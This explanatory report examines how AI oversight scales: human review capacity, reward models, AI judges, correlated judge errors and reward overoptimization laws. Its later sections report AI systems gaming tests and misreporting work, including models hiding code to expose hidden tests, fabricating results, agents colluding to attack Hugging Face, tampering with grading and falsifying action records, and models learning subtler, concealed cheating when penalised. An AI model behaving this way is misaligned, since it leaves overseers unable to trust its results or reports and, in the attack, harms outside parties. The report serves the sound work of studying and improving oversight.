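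Adding people can also make the result worse. Suppose eleven evaluators vote on a wrong answer and each independently has a 41% chance of approving it, the rate before RLHF in the first setting that Wen and colleagues tested. The majority approves it 27% of the time, less often than a single evaluator would. At 65%, the rate after RLHF, the majority approves it 85% of the time. Real answers vary in how convincing they are, and voting helps only with wrong answers that fool fewer than half of the evaluators. Sampling has a similar weakness. If the bank's engineers recognise only half of the faults they read, they will estimate a 2% fault rate at about 1% from a random sample, and a larger sample will make them more confident in the wrong figure.

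Asking people to explain their choices may not expose such mistakes. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose the better of two AI answers. The study sometimes secretly presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen, and asked them to justify it. Participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps, and their justifications were as long as their justifications for choices they had really made.

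### The human work that remains

Developers can ease the shortage of labellers by having a model judge outputs, but someone still has to choose the principles it follows. Wu's participants agreed with the labels in a widely used preference dataset only 56% of the time, so a developer who automates labelling has to decide whose preferences the labels should follow. People also set the direction of more autonomous work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, nine Claude agents ran a safety research project by themselves but were given the problem to start from.

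People also have to check the models that do the labelling. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a popular dataset of AI-rated answers, which somebody found months after the dataset's release by inspecting the data by hand. Correcting the scores changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

Extra automated judges are only a partial substitute for such inspection, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that nine leading models acting as judges are worth about two independent votes. If every pair of judges has the same correlation $\rho$ between its errors, then $n$ judges are worth

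$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent votes. Nine judges worth two votes would imply a $\rho$ of about 0.44, in which case no number of similar judges would ever be worth more than 2.3 votes.

People are not especially good at this check either. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts caught 44% of the errors that researchers had planted in an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos, and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. Relying on an automated checker can also hide a lack of human skill, because results can stay good until the checker fails. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of an organisation that detects 91.1% of errors with a checker but only 50% without it. To catch 90% unaided, it would need about 3.4 times its current human capability.

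The people in charge must also decide what counts as a failure. According to Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor*, OpenAI disclosed six incidents in September 2026 in which its models had, among other things, fabricated a citation and sought credentials without authorisation. A made-up citation is clearly a fault, but an agent that tries another login when the first one fails might be showing initiative or breaking a rule. Someone has to decide which before a monitor can look for it.

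None of this work has to grow in proportion to the number of outputs. A set of principles takes as long to write for a thousand answers as for a million. New kinds of task, new checkers and new ways of failing do require more work, so the hours people spend may stay flat as $W$ grows but rise with $K$, the capability of the supervised model.

### Can a little judgment go far enough?

A small amount of human judgment might therefore suffice if people apply it in the right places. Suppose the bank adds a filter that flags 90% of faulty changes and 5% of sound ones. Out of 6,000 changes, it will flag about 402, which the ten engineers can easily read. If they recognise every fault they see, they will stop 90% of the faults instead of 10%. At about 9,000 changes a week, the filter will flag as many as the engineers can read, and beyond that it will need a lower rate of false alarms. Anthropic's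 much stricter screening blocked about 21,000 actions in August. At ten minutes each, 22 full-time employees could examine them all, although that would not reveal what the screening had let through.

Models can also help people decide which answers to check. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) found that, on a test of academic knowledge, a model of the same size from another family could pick out a model's wrong answers as well as a much stronger model could. The stronger model did better on trivia questions. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* raises the more ambitious possibility of teaching a model about all the good traits its developers want, training it on the ones people can easily check, and hoping it develops the others too.

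Targeted review is probably the best answer to the limit on how much people can check, but it depends on the filter detecting faults and the engineers recognising them. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that stronger models' errors are harder for other models to detect, because obvious slips such as self-contradictions become rarer. If the bank's filter flagged only half of the faulty changes, the engineers would read 354 changes instead of 402, but 60 faults would get past the filter instead of 12.

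## Reusing human judgment through reward models and AI judges

The bank's filter makes better use of the engineers' time by choosing which changes they read. The bank could also train a model on their verdicts to predict what they would say about changes they never see. This is amortization, in which a developer collects scarce human judgments once and reuses them many times through a learned model. RLHF works this way, and developers have since begun using language models to supply the judgments as well.

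### From comparisons to scores

People first compare pairs of outputs, such as two resignation letters. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) chose comparisons because they found people much more consistent at picking the better of two options than at scoring each one.

The developer then fits a reward model, which reads a letter and outputs a number $r$. The Bradley-Terry formula turns two of these numbers into the probability that a person prefers letter A to letter B:

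$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability is $7.39/(7.39+2.72)$, or about 73%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result. The difference between two chess players' ratings similarly predicts how often one beats the other.

Training adjusts the scores to make people's choices more probable. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the letter the person chose. If A scores 1 higher than B, the loss is 0.31 when the person picks A and 1.31 when they pick B, so a surprising choice changes the scores more. If 73 out of 100 people pick A, the average loss is lowest when A scores about 1 higher than B.

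Finally, the developer trains the supervised model by reinforcement learning, using the reward model to score each new letter. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because pushing the score too high makes the letters worse, a problem called overoptimization.

### How far the labels stretch

Christiano and colleagues tested the idea on simulated robots and Atari games. People watched pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds and took three to five seconds to choose between them. With 700 comparisons, the robots nearly matched what ordinary reinforcement learning achieved with the true reward. Results on the Atari games, which used 5,500 comparisons, were more mixed. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward, from 900 comparisons collected in under an hour.

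People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the systems did. Labelling an Atari game took about five hours and would have cost roughly \$36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about \$25 for computing. The researchers concluded that reducing the number of labels further already had diminishing returns.

For InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues had about 40 contractors rank four to nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Ranking nine answers produces 36 pairs, but the 36 judgments aren't independent. When they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. They solved this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together.

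By these figures, the contractors ranked between 132,000 and 297,000 answers. Each reinforcement learning run then used the reward model to score 256,000 new answers to prompts that nobody had labelled, so one run involved about as many automated judgments as human ones. OpenAI saved most of the labour by using the same reward model to train models of three sizes, in two variants each. Those six runs scored about 1.5 million answers in total, five to twelve times as many as people had ranked. A developer could score a billion more with the same reward model, so this step scales very well in the labour sense.

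### Noise, bias and coverage

Reusing human judgments also reuses some of their mistakes. Random mistakes do the least harm. Suppose everyone would prefer letter A to letter B on reflection, but a fifth of the labels mistakenly favor B. A wins 80% of the comparisons, so the reward model learns to score it higher by $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.39. The mistakes shrink this gap but don't change which letter scores higher, and more labels make the estimate more precise.

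Now suppose letter B misstates the notice period, but 60% of people prefer it because it sounds more confident. The gap becomes $\ln(0.4/0.6)$, or about −0.41, and the reward model ranks letter B higher. Increasing the number of comparisons from 100 to 10,000 reduces the standard error of the 60% from about 5 percentage points to half a point, so the extra labels only make the reward model more likely to reproduce the mistake.

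A developer can adjust the formula to allow for occasional mistakes by labellers. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, which caps the probability of choosing the better clip at 95%, however much better it is. Bias is harder to allow for, because the developer has to know the kind of bias. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, warns that leaving a labeller's systematic bias out of the model can lead to poor conclusions about what the labeller wants.

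*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) reports that crowdworkers had rewarded an earlier Anthropic assistant for evasive replies to harmful requests. The assistant often refused to answer controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. InstructGPT had a related problem with its instructions to labellers. OpenAI told them to put helpfulness first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Collecting more labels under the training instructions would have taught the model the wrong priority more precisely.

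People's disagreements also limit what a reward model can learn. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Reward models trained on four-fifths of the labellers predicted those labellers' choices on new comparisons with 72.4% accuracy, and the remaining fifth's choices with 69.6% accuracy. If labellers choose independently, even a perfect predictor of the majority's choice could match individual labels at most about 84% of the time. The small drop for unfamiliar labellers is encouraging, but Ouyang and colleagues recruited both groups in the same way, and they say the method aligns the model to the preferences of a specific group rather than to human values in general.

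A reward model is also limited by the range of behavior its labels cover. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their labels at the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the goal. In the table-tennis game Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long, repetitive rallies. The early labels came from a system that played badly, so they held little information about good play. Collecting labels throughout training avoided this problem.

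A reward model can be useful somewhat beyond the cases people labelled. InstructGPT's data was more than 96% English, but the model sometimes followed instructions in other languages and could answer questions about code. Developers can't tell how far a reward model generalizes without checking new cases. A more capable model will produce more outputs unlike those in the old dataset, so each generation may need new human labels.

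### Judges that apply written principles

A developer can reduce the need for human labels by writing down what makes an answer good and having a language model judge answers by that description. In Constitutional AI, the best-known example, Bai and colleagues wanted an assistant that declined harmful requests without being evasive, and they replaced the human labels for harmfulness with about ten principles in ordinary English.

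They used the principles in two stages. In the first, a model trained only to be helpful answered a harmful request, such as for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. The researchers then told it to criticise its answer according to a principle and rewrite it. After several rounds with randomly chosen principles, they trained a model on the final versions. In the second stage, this model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and a language model chose the one that better fitted a principle. These choices replaced human comparisons in the usual process of training a reward model and then using it to train the model that writes the answers.

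Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to ones trained on human labels for harmfulness. This also shows how an AI judge can correct a systematic human error. The researchers first had to notice the evasiveness and recognise it as a problem, but they could then change the written instructions without collecting tens of thousands of new labels.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared AI and human labels more directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They trained one model on AI labels and another on human labels, then asked people to compare each model's outputs with those of a baseline model without this training. For harmless dialogue, people instead rated each reply separately.

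| Task and measure | Trained on human labels | Trained on AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the baseline's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the baseline's | 64% | 63% |
| Replies rated harmless (baseline 64%) | 76% | 88% |

The differences on the first two tasks were not statistically significant. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. The judge didn't need to be larger than the model it was training. On summaries, people preferred the model trained with a same-size judge to the baseline 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the model trained with a much larger judge.

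AI judges have their own biases. Lee and colleagues found that the order of two answers could affect which one a model chose, especially if the model was small. To correct for this, they had the judge compare each pair in both orders and averaged the results. This bias is easy to recognise and correct because the order shouldn't matter, but there is no such simple test for a preference for confident wrong answers.

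They also tried leaving out the reward model and having a language model score every new answer from 1 to 10 during training. A reward model can become out of date as the supervised model's answers become less like the ones the reward model learned from. A general language model avoids this problem because it didn't learn to score from a particular set of those answers. With judges of the same size, people preferred this method's summaries to the usual method's 60% of the time. The developer no longer has to train and update a reward model, but has to run the language model on every answer.

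A rubric breaks the standard into separate items, which makes a judge's decisions easier to inspect than a single score would. One rubric reproduced in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) has four levels for following instructions and four for accuracy. An answer that gives one example when the question asks for three counts as "Partially Adhered", the second-highest level for following instructions.

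To use a rubric as a reward, a developer has to turn its levels into numbers and combine them. Suppose the levels are worth 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Answer A follows every instruction but is mostly incorrect, and answer B misses an instruction but is completely accurate. With equal weights, B scores 0.875 and A scores 0.625. If following instructions counts for 80% of the total, A scores 0.85 and B scores 0.80. Training would then favour the mostly incorrect answer, even though the judge applied the rubric perfectly.

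### What makes a judge more accurate

Bai and colleagues tested how well language models of up to 52 billion parameters could pick the better answer in 438 pairs that the researchers had already judged. Larger models did better, and writing out a chain of thought before choosing helped them significantly. Averaging over five chains of thought gave a small further improvement. The trend suggested that models with more than 52 billion parameters would match reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

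Later results are less uniform. *RM-R1* (2025) notes that in two families of ordinary reward models, InternLM2 and Skywork, versions with 7 or 8 billion parameters outperformed versions with 20 or 27 billion. It also describes judges with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained to reason in words before giving a verdict. The larger judges had higher average accuracy across three benchmarks and gained more from the training. Reasoning may allow a judge to benefit from its size, but three sizes from one family of models are weak evidence for a scaling law, and even the largest judge had less than a fifth of GPT-3's parameters.

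More data also helps a reward model imitate its teacher. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the standard of quality and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters to imitate it. With 300 comparisons per prompt, the datasets ranged from 600 comparisons on two prompts to 300,000 on 1,000 prompts. A single formula, based on the square root of a logarithm, fitted the results well across model sizes, levels of labelling noise and ways of optimising against the reward.

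This is a useful way to study how reliably developers can predict the effect of adding more data. But the large model's scores were correct by definition, so the experiment can't show what happens when the teacher is systematically wrong. It corresponds to the random slips above, not to the confident letter.

Compute at answering time can also help by letting a model write several candidate answers for a judge to choose from. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyses a simple, solvable mathematical model of this, in which the judge's scoring rule can differ from the true one. If the two rules are close enough, each extra candidate reduces the error, though the benefit depends sharply on how close they are. The advantage of using compute for candidates instead of training shrinks as tasks get harder. Tests with a small language model showed a similar pattern when the judge was nearly ideal.

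An AI judge can be part of a method that scales with compute, but only if its standard is already close to the right one, which is hard to check for work that people can't evaluate.

### Where the judge's standards come from

AI judges clearly remove much of the human limit on how many judgments can be collected, and the results of Lee and colleagues suggest that they can do so with little loss of quality on ordinary tasks. Some people present them as removing the human limit altogether.

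Constitutional AI still used a lot of human work. People wrote the principles and a few worked examples. Crowdworkers supplied many of the harmful prompts by trying to provoke earlier models, and they supplied all the helpfulness labels. Models already got more than 90% of an earlier set of comparisons right, so the researchers wrote 217 harder ones to test whether models could judge. Crowdworkers then compared the finished assistants. Bai and colleagues say they chose the principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way for research, and that a wider group should revise them before anyone relies on such a method.

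A judge with a written standard also has to determine whether an answer meets it, which is a factual question. Under the rubric described above, an answer with a misquoted figure counts as "Mostly Accurate" if the mistake doesn't affect the conclusion. The judge has to know that the figure is wrong and that the conclusion holds without it. That may be easy in a chat about holiday destinations, but it may be the hardest part of reviewing a new scientific paper, and rewording the rubric can't supply the missing knowledge.

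The usual way to test a judge is to see how often it agrees with people, and this has the same weakness. Lee and colleagues counted an AI label as correct if it matched the human label. For summaries, they did this only on examples where the human labeller had been highly confident, and agreement is a sensible measure there. But where people are often wrong, a judge that copies their mistakes will score higher than one that corrects them.

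Developers can use a few careful human labels to correct many cheap AI ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes work from 2026 that combines the two and proves that, under certain conditions, the result recovers people's preferences. Suppose an AI judge picks the longer answer in 65% of 100,000 comparisons, but people who check a random 1,000 of them pick it in only 55%. The developer can then adjust for the judge picking longer answers about 10 percentage points too often. The human sample can be small because it only has to measure the judge's bias. But if people also favour length for bad reasons, the correction will leave their bias in place. Mixing human and AI labels also doesn't always help in practice. Lee and colleagues tried it and saw no improvement over human labels alone.

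Bai and colleagues say AI judging may work for more powerful systems if the supervising model stays aligned and its abilities grow in proportion to those of the model it supervises. A judge can be inexpensive to run without meeting either condition.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Developers could try to meet the condition about ability by upgrading the judge whenever they upgrade the supervised model. That works best if the two models make different mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that mistakes overlapped more among more capable models.

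Counting how often two models agree would be misleading, because two accurate models agree often simply by being right. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with unrelated mistakes, will both be right on 81% of questions and both be wrong on 1%. They will therefore match on 82% by chance. An older measure called error consistency corrects for this:

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

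Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected by chance. If the two models match on 91% of questions, $k$ is $(0.91-0.82)/(1-0.82)$, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as disagreement and to account for each model's confidence.

They then had nine models judge answers from 39 models to questions from a demanding academic test. Without an answer key, the judges had to mark each answer right or wrong from their own knowledge. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose answers resembled its own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of these higher marks were deserved, because accurate models give similar answers. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but remained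 significant for all nine.

A judge's favouritism toward models similar to itself can reverse a ranking. In one case, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the test, scored with an answer key, the Llama model got 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%. Excluding a judge's relatives wouldn't solve the problem, because the favouritism extended to similar models from other families.

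Goel and colleagues grouped 130 models by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in the same group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Early results from models with a different internal design suggested that changing the design alone might not make mistakes more varied.

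The study measured similarity using only multiple-choice questions, and it found a correlation between similarity and favouritism without showing that similarity causes favouritism. It also used older models than those companies now use as judges. The correlation was weaker for larger judges, and their scores followed true accuracy more closely. A better judge may therefore show less favouritism while still sharing more of the supervised model's blind spots.

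Suppose the supervised model gets 10% of answers wrong and the judge misses 30% of those, so 3% of all answers are wrong and get through. The developer then upgrades both models. The new supervised model gets only 5% wrong, but the new judge shares more of its blind spots and misses 60% of the wrong answers, so the share that gets through is still 3%. A real judge could do better or worse than in this example, so a developer has to measure how many of the supervised model's own mistakes the judge catches, using questions with known answers, and repeat the test whenever either model changes.

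## Methods that weaken as the optimizer grows stronger

An unchanged judge can become less reliable when the model it judges searches through more options. Suppose the bank's coding model writes several versions of each change and submits the one that the reviewing model scores highest. One version in a thousand has a fault that makes the reviewing model score it above every sound version. If the coding model writes only one version, the bank gets such a fault 0.1% of the time. With 100 versions it gets one about 10% of the time, and with 1,000 versions about 63% of the time.

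The optimizer is whatever searches for a high score. It can be a procedure that selects among candidates, a training process, or the supervised model itself as it works on a task. The score is the proxy reward, and the quality it is supposed to measure is the true reward. Overoptimization means raising the proxy reward so far that the true reward falls. It is a case of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

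### How the true reward rises and falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect for reward models trained on comparisons. Enough human labels would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model built for InstructGPT in place of human labellers and treated its score as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these pairs. They then optimised a language model's answers against a smaller reward model and tracked the score from the large one.

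They tried two optimizers. In best-of-$n$ selection, the language model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. Gao and colleagues measured how far each optimizer had moved from the starting model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

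Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the starting model gives answer $y$, and $\pi(y)$ is the probability after optimization. The average is over answers drawn from $\pi$. If a model used to give an answer 1% of the time and now always gives it, the divergence is $\log 100$, or about 4.6. For best-of-$n$ selection, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$.

The formulas are simplest in terms of the square root of the divergence, $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. The true reward, counted from the starting model's average, followed

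$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

with separate constants $a$ and $b$ for each optimizer. The constant $a$ sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and $b$ sets how soon it turns down.

With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, the gain from best-of-$n$ selection peaks at $a^2/4b = 1$ when $d = a/2b = 2$, which takes about 148 candidates. The gain falls back to zero at $d = 4$. The last column shows the effect of a better reward model that halves $b$.

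| Candidates | Distance $d$ | Gain with $b = 0.25$ | Gain with $b = 0.125$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 | 1.01 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 | 1.69 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 | 1.91 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |

With the original reward model, selection scales with compute up to 148 candidates, after which extra compute makes the answers worse. The proxy reward keeps rising, so a developer who watches only that score will not notice the decline. Halving $b$ doubles the peak gain, but reaching the new peak takes 24 million candidates.

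For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at $\log d = a/b - 1$. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, it reaches 1.36 at $d = 2.72$ and falls to zero at $d = 7.39$. This formula can't hold very near the starting point because its slope there is infinite. The best-of-$n$ formula has better support. Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, then ran the experiment with up to 60,000. The formula predicted the new results well.

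### Why the true reward falls

Random errors in the score can't by themselves explain the fall. Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed. Choosing high scores then favours lucky noise as well as quality, and the share of any rise in the score that reflects real quality is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If quality has three times the variance of the noise, three-quarters of each improvement in the proxy reward is real. The true reward therefore keeps rising, but more slowly than the proxy.

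Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. If longer answers were usually better in the training data, the reward model may learn to reward length. This works until the optimizer produces answers far longer than any in the data, where extra length no longer helps. The researchers had seen optimized models write very long answers in other InstructGPT experiments, even when people would have preferred short ones.

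### Larger reward models and larger supervised models

Larger reward models were more robust to optimization. For reinforcement learning, $a$ was about the same for reward models of all sizes, while $b$ fell smoothly, roughly logarithmically with the number of parameters. A developer could therefore predict the peak for a larger reward model from results with smaller ones.

Training the reward model on more comparisons also helped, but only beyond about 2,000. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons raised the true reward substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons left it unchanged.

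The result for the supervised model is more surprising. Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started with better answers and gained less from optimization, but its true reward peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point, and the gap between proxy and true reward was almost the same. The larger model also moved a shorter distance in the same number of training steps.

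A fivefold increase in size did not make the supervised model better at exploiting the reward model, which is an encouraging sign that the method scales with capability. But the experiment compared only two sizes, and both models were weak by current standards. Gao and colleagues warned that their laws might break down once models could deliberately manipulate the score, which theirs could not. The experiment also leaves out any difference between the labels and what people want, because it defined the true reward as a model's score.

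### Later tests of the laws

Some newer methods train a language model directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4's preferences between answers stand in for the true reward. A formula quadratic in $d$, which Gao and colleagues found for best-of-$n$ selection, fitted about as well. The rise and fall in true reward therefore seems general, but the exact curve is less certain. Correcting for answer length did not stop overoptimization and may have made it worse, so removing one known flaw from the score is not enough.

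*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the 2026 work with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as its standard, adds the number of labels to the law. In its theoretical model, the gain can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ is the spread in quality among answers, and $p$ is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Whichever of $K$ and $\log(1+2pM)$ is smaller sets the limit. In the simplest case, $p = 1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling on the gain by only 37%.

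The formula agrees with the early rise that Gao and colleagues saw, and it still fitted the experiments well when random noise had changed a third of the labels. Its exact shape is uncertain, because for the smallest reward model a plain logarithm fitted about as well as the square root of a logarithm. The experiments also selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training it. They are good evidence that labels give diminishing returns, but they can't rule out the deliberate manipulation that Gao and colleagues warned about.

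### Cheating on tests in 2025 and 2026

Much of the training of more recent models uses automatic checks, which a model can pass in ways the designer did not intend. Researchers call this reward hacking. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, traces it from accidental tricks to elaborate ones. In an early example, made well known by OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a boat-racing program circled to collect bonuses instead of finishing the race.

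METR (2026) encountered this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June. It defined cheating as any attempt to exploit a bug in the test environment or use a strategy the task ruled out. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would face. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

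METR estimated the length of task that the model could complete half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheats as failures, more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes, and 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, when it left them out. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. R&D World reports that OpenAI also acknowledges cheating and fabricated research results in its documentation for the model.

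Beren (2026) says in *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* that reward hacking has become worse and more sophisticated with scale. Rogero's survey gives good support for the growth in sophistication, but the evidence on frequency is mixed. The software company Cursor found that more capable models generally cheated more, except among GPT models. More capable models also generally cheated more on the ImpossibleBench benchmark, except among Claude models, but they cheated less on another benchmark, SpecBench.

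Part of the explanation may be that a more capable model can do more tasks honestly and so has less to gain from cheating on them. Rogero cites a benchmark on which models that behaved well on standard tasks sometimes cheated on harder versions. A developer who tests each new model on the same tasks could see cheating fall, even if newer models would cheat as much as before on work at the edge of their ability.

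Evidence from a single training run bears more directly on the optimizer's strength. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, gave OpenAI's o3 conflicting information about what its user wanted and what its grader would reward. According to Rogero, the model increasingly favoured the grader as training went on. Instructions did not reduce reward hacking in a 2025 METR test that Rogero cites. A model hacked the reward in 80% of attempts with the original prompt, 80% when asked not to cheat, and 95% when asked to use only methods the designer probably intended.

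### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking skills. Each agent had to exploit a particular software weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag as proof. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

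Many of the agents had impossible tasks because of mistakes in the test. Within hours they had worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could produce the right flag without exploiting anything. As far as METR could tell, submitting it would have worked. But the agents expected the scorer to read the record of their work and reject any flag obtained improperly, a check OpenAI had not implemented.

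The agents then spent days looking for ways to fool it. They tried to replace the target software with an easier version, tamper with the grading, and alter the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records that METR evaluated contained falsified commands, all on a small scale. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

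Gao and colleagues' formulas describe an optimizer that can choose among answers but can't alter the reward model, whereas these agents could act on the system that scored them. thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, argues that taking over the grading becomes the best option when a task is hard enough, though he allows that an AI might stop once it has its reward. The case fits this argument well because the agents with impossible tasks could pass only by cheating.

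The Hugging Face incident is weaker evidence about how common such behaviour is or what causes it, because the agents were running in a test under unusual conditions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced such misbehaviour. Rogero describes one way this could happen. OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system during training for more than two months, and OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed. OpenAI patched the weaknesses and continued training, but days later the models found another way to communicate through the same system.

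### Penalties and subtler cheating

Paul Christiano argues that models penalised for detected cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping, and that nobody can yet count on any of the available fixes, according to an unsigned summary published with the text of his Hinton Lectures. Christiano, who helped invent RLHF and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave the lectures in Toronto in November 2026, speaking for himself. El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026) reports his explanation that training gives models a high reward for good results and so encourages both cheating and large efforts to cover it up.

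Suppose a model scores 1 for a success or an undetected cheat, −1 for a cheat that the developer catches, and 0 for an honest failure. An honest attempt at a hard task succeeds 20% of the time, so it scores 0.2 on average. A crude cheat that the developer catches 90% of the time averages −0.8, while a subtle one caught 10% of the time averages 0.8. Training will therefore discourage the crude cheat and encourage the subtle one.

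Unless the penalty is raised, honesty earns the highest expected reward only if the developer has a more than 40% chance of catching even the subtlest cheat the model can find. On an impossible task, where an honest attempt always scores 0, the chance must be more than 50%. If the chance of detection is only 10%, a penalty larger than 7 would also make honesty the better strategy. But a penalty that large severely punishes honest work that the check flags by mistake, and it has no effect on a cheat that the check never catches. As the supervised model becomes more capable, it may find subtler cheats, so a penalty that once favoured honesty can come to favour concealment.

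Some experimental evidence supports this. Transformer's *Misaligned AI is no longer just theory* (2025) reports that when OpenAI penalised a model for stating an intention to cheat, the model stopped stating it but kept cheating. The agents in July also turned to concealment because they expected a check, although that happened during a test, not through training with penalties.

OpenAI detected and reported overt misbehaviour by GPT-5.6 Sol, which somewhat reassured METR because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR could become more worried if future models appeared to misbehave much less, since they might have learned to evade detection. A fall in detected misbehaviour is therefore good news only if the rate of detection has not fallen too.

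Some developers try to limit the damage instead. Rogero reports Anthropic's finding that a model that learned to hack rewards also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behavior in casual chats but not in more complex tasks. Telling the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable worked better, apparently because the model could then exploit a flawed test without also learning to disobey. The technique has known gaps, and it doesn't make the flawed score more accurate.

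### Stopping earlier

A developer can limit over-optimization by stopping sooner, provided they can tell roughly where the true reward peaks. The estimate doesn't need to be precise. In the example above, choosing from 1,000 candidates instead of 148 loses only 5% of the gain. But finding the peak requires a trustworthy measure of the true reward, such as careful human checks of a sample at several stages. If people can't recognise good work, their checks won't show when it starts getting worse.

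*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* gives a rule for when nobody has measured the peak. The permitted divergence should grow in step with $\log(pM)$, because a smaller allowance leaves information in the labels unused and a larger one risks overoptimization. With $p = 1$, 600 comparisons support a divergence of about 7.1. Doubling the divergence to 14.2 would take about 720,000 comparisons, so the number of labels needed grows very quickly as a developer optimizes further.

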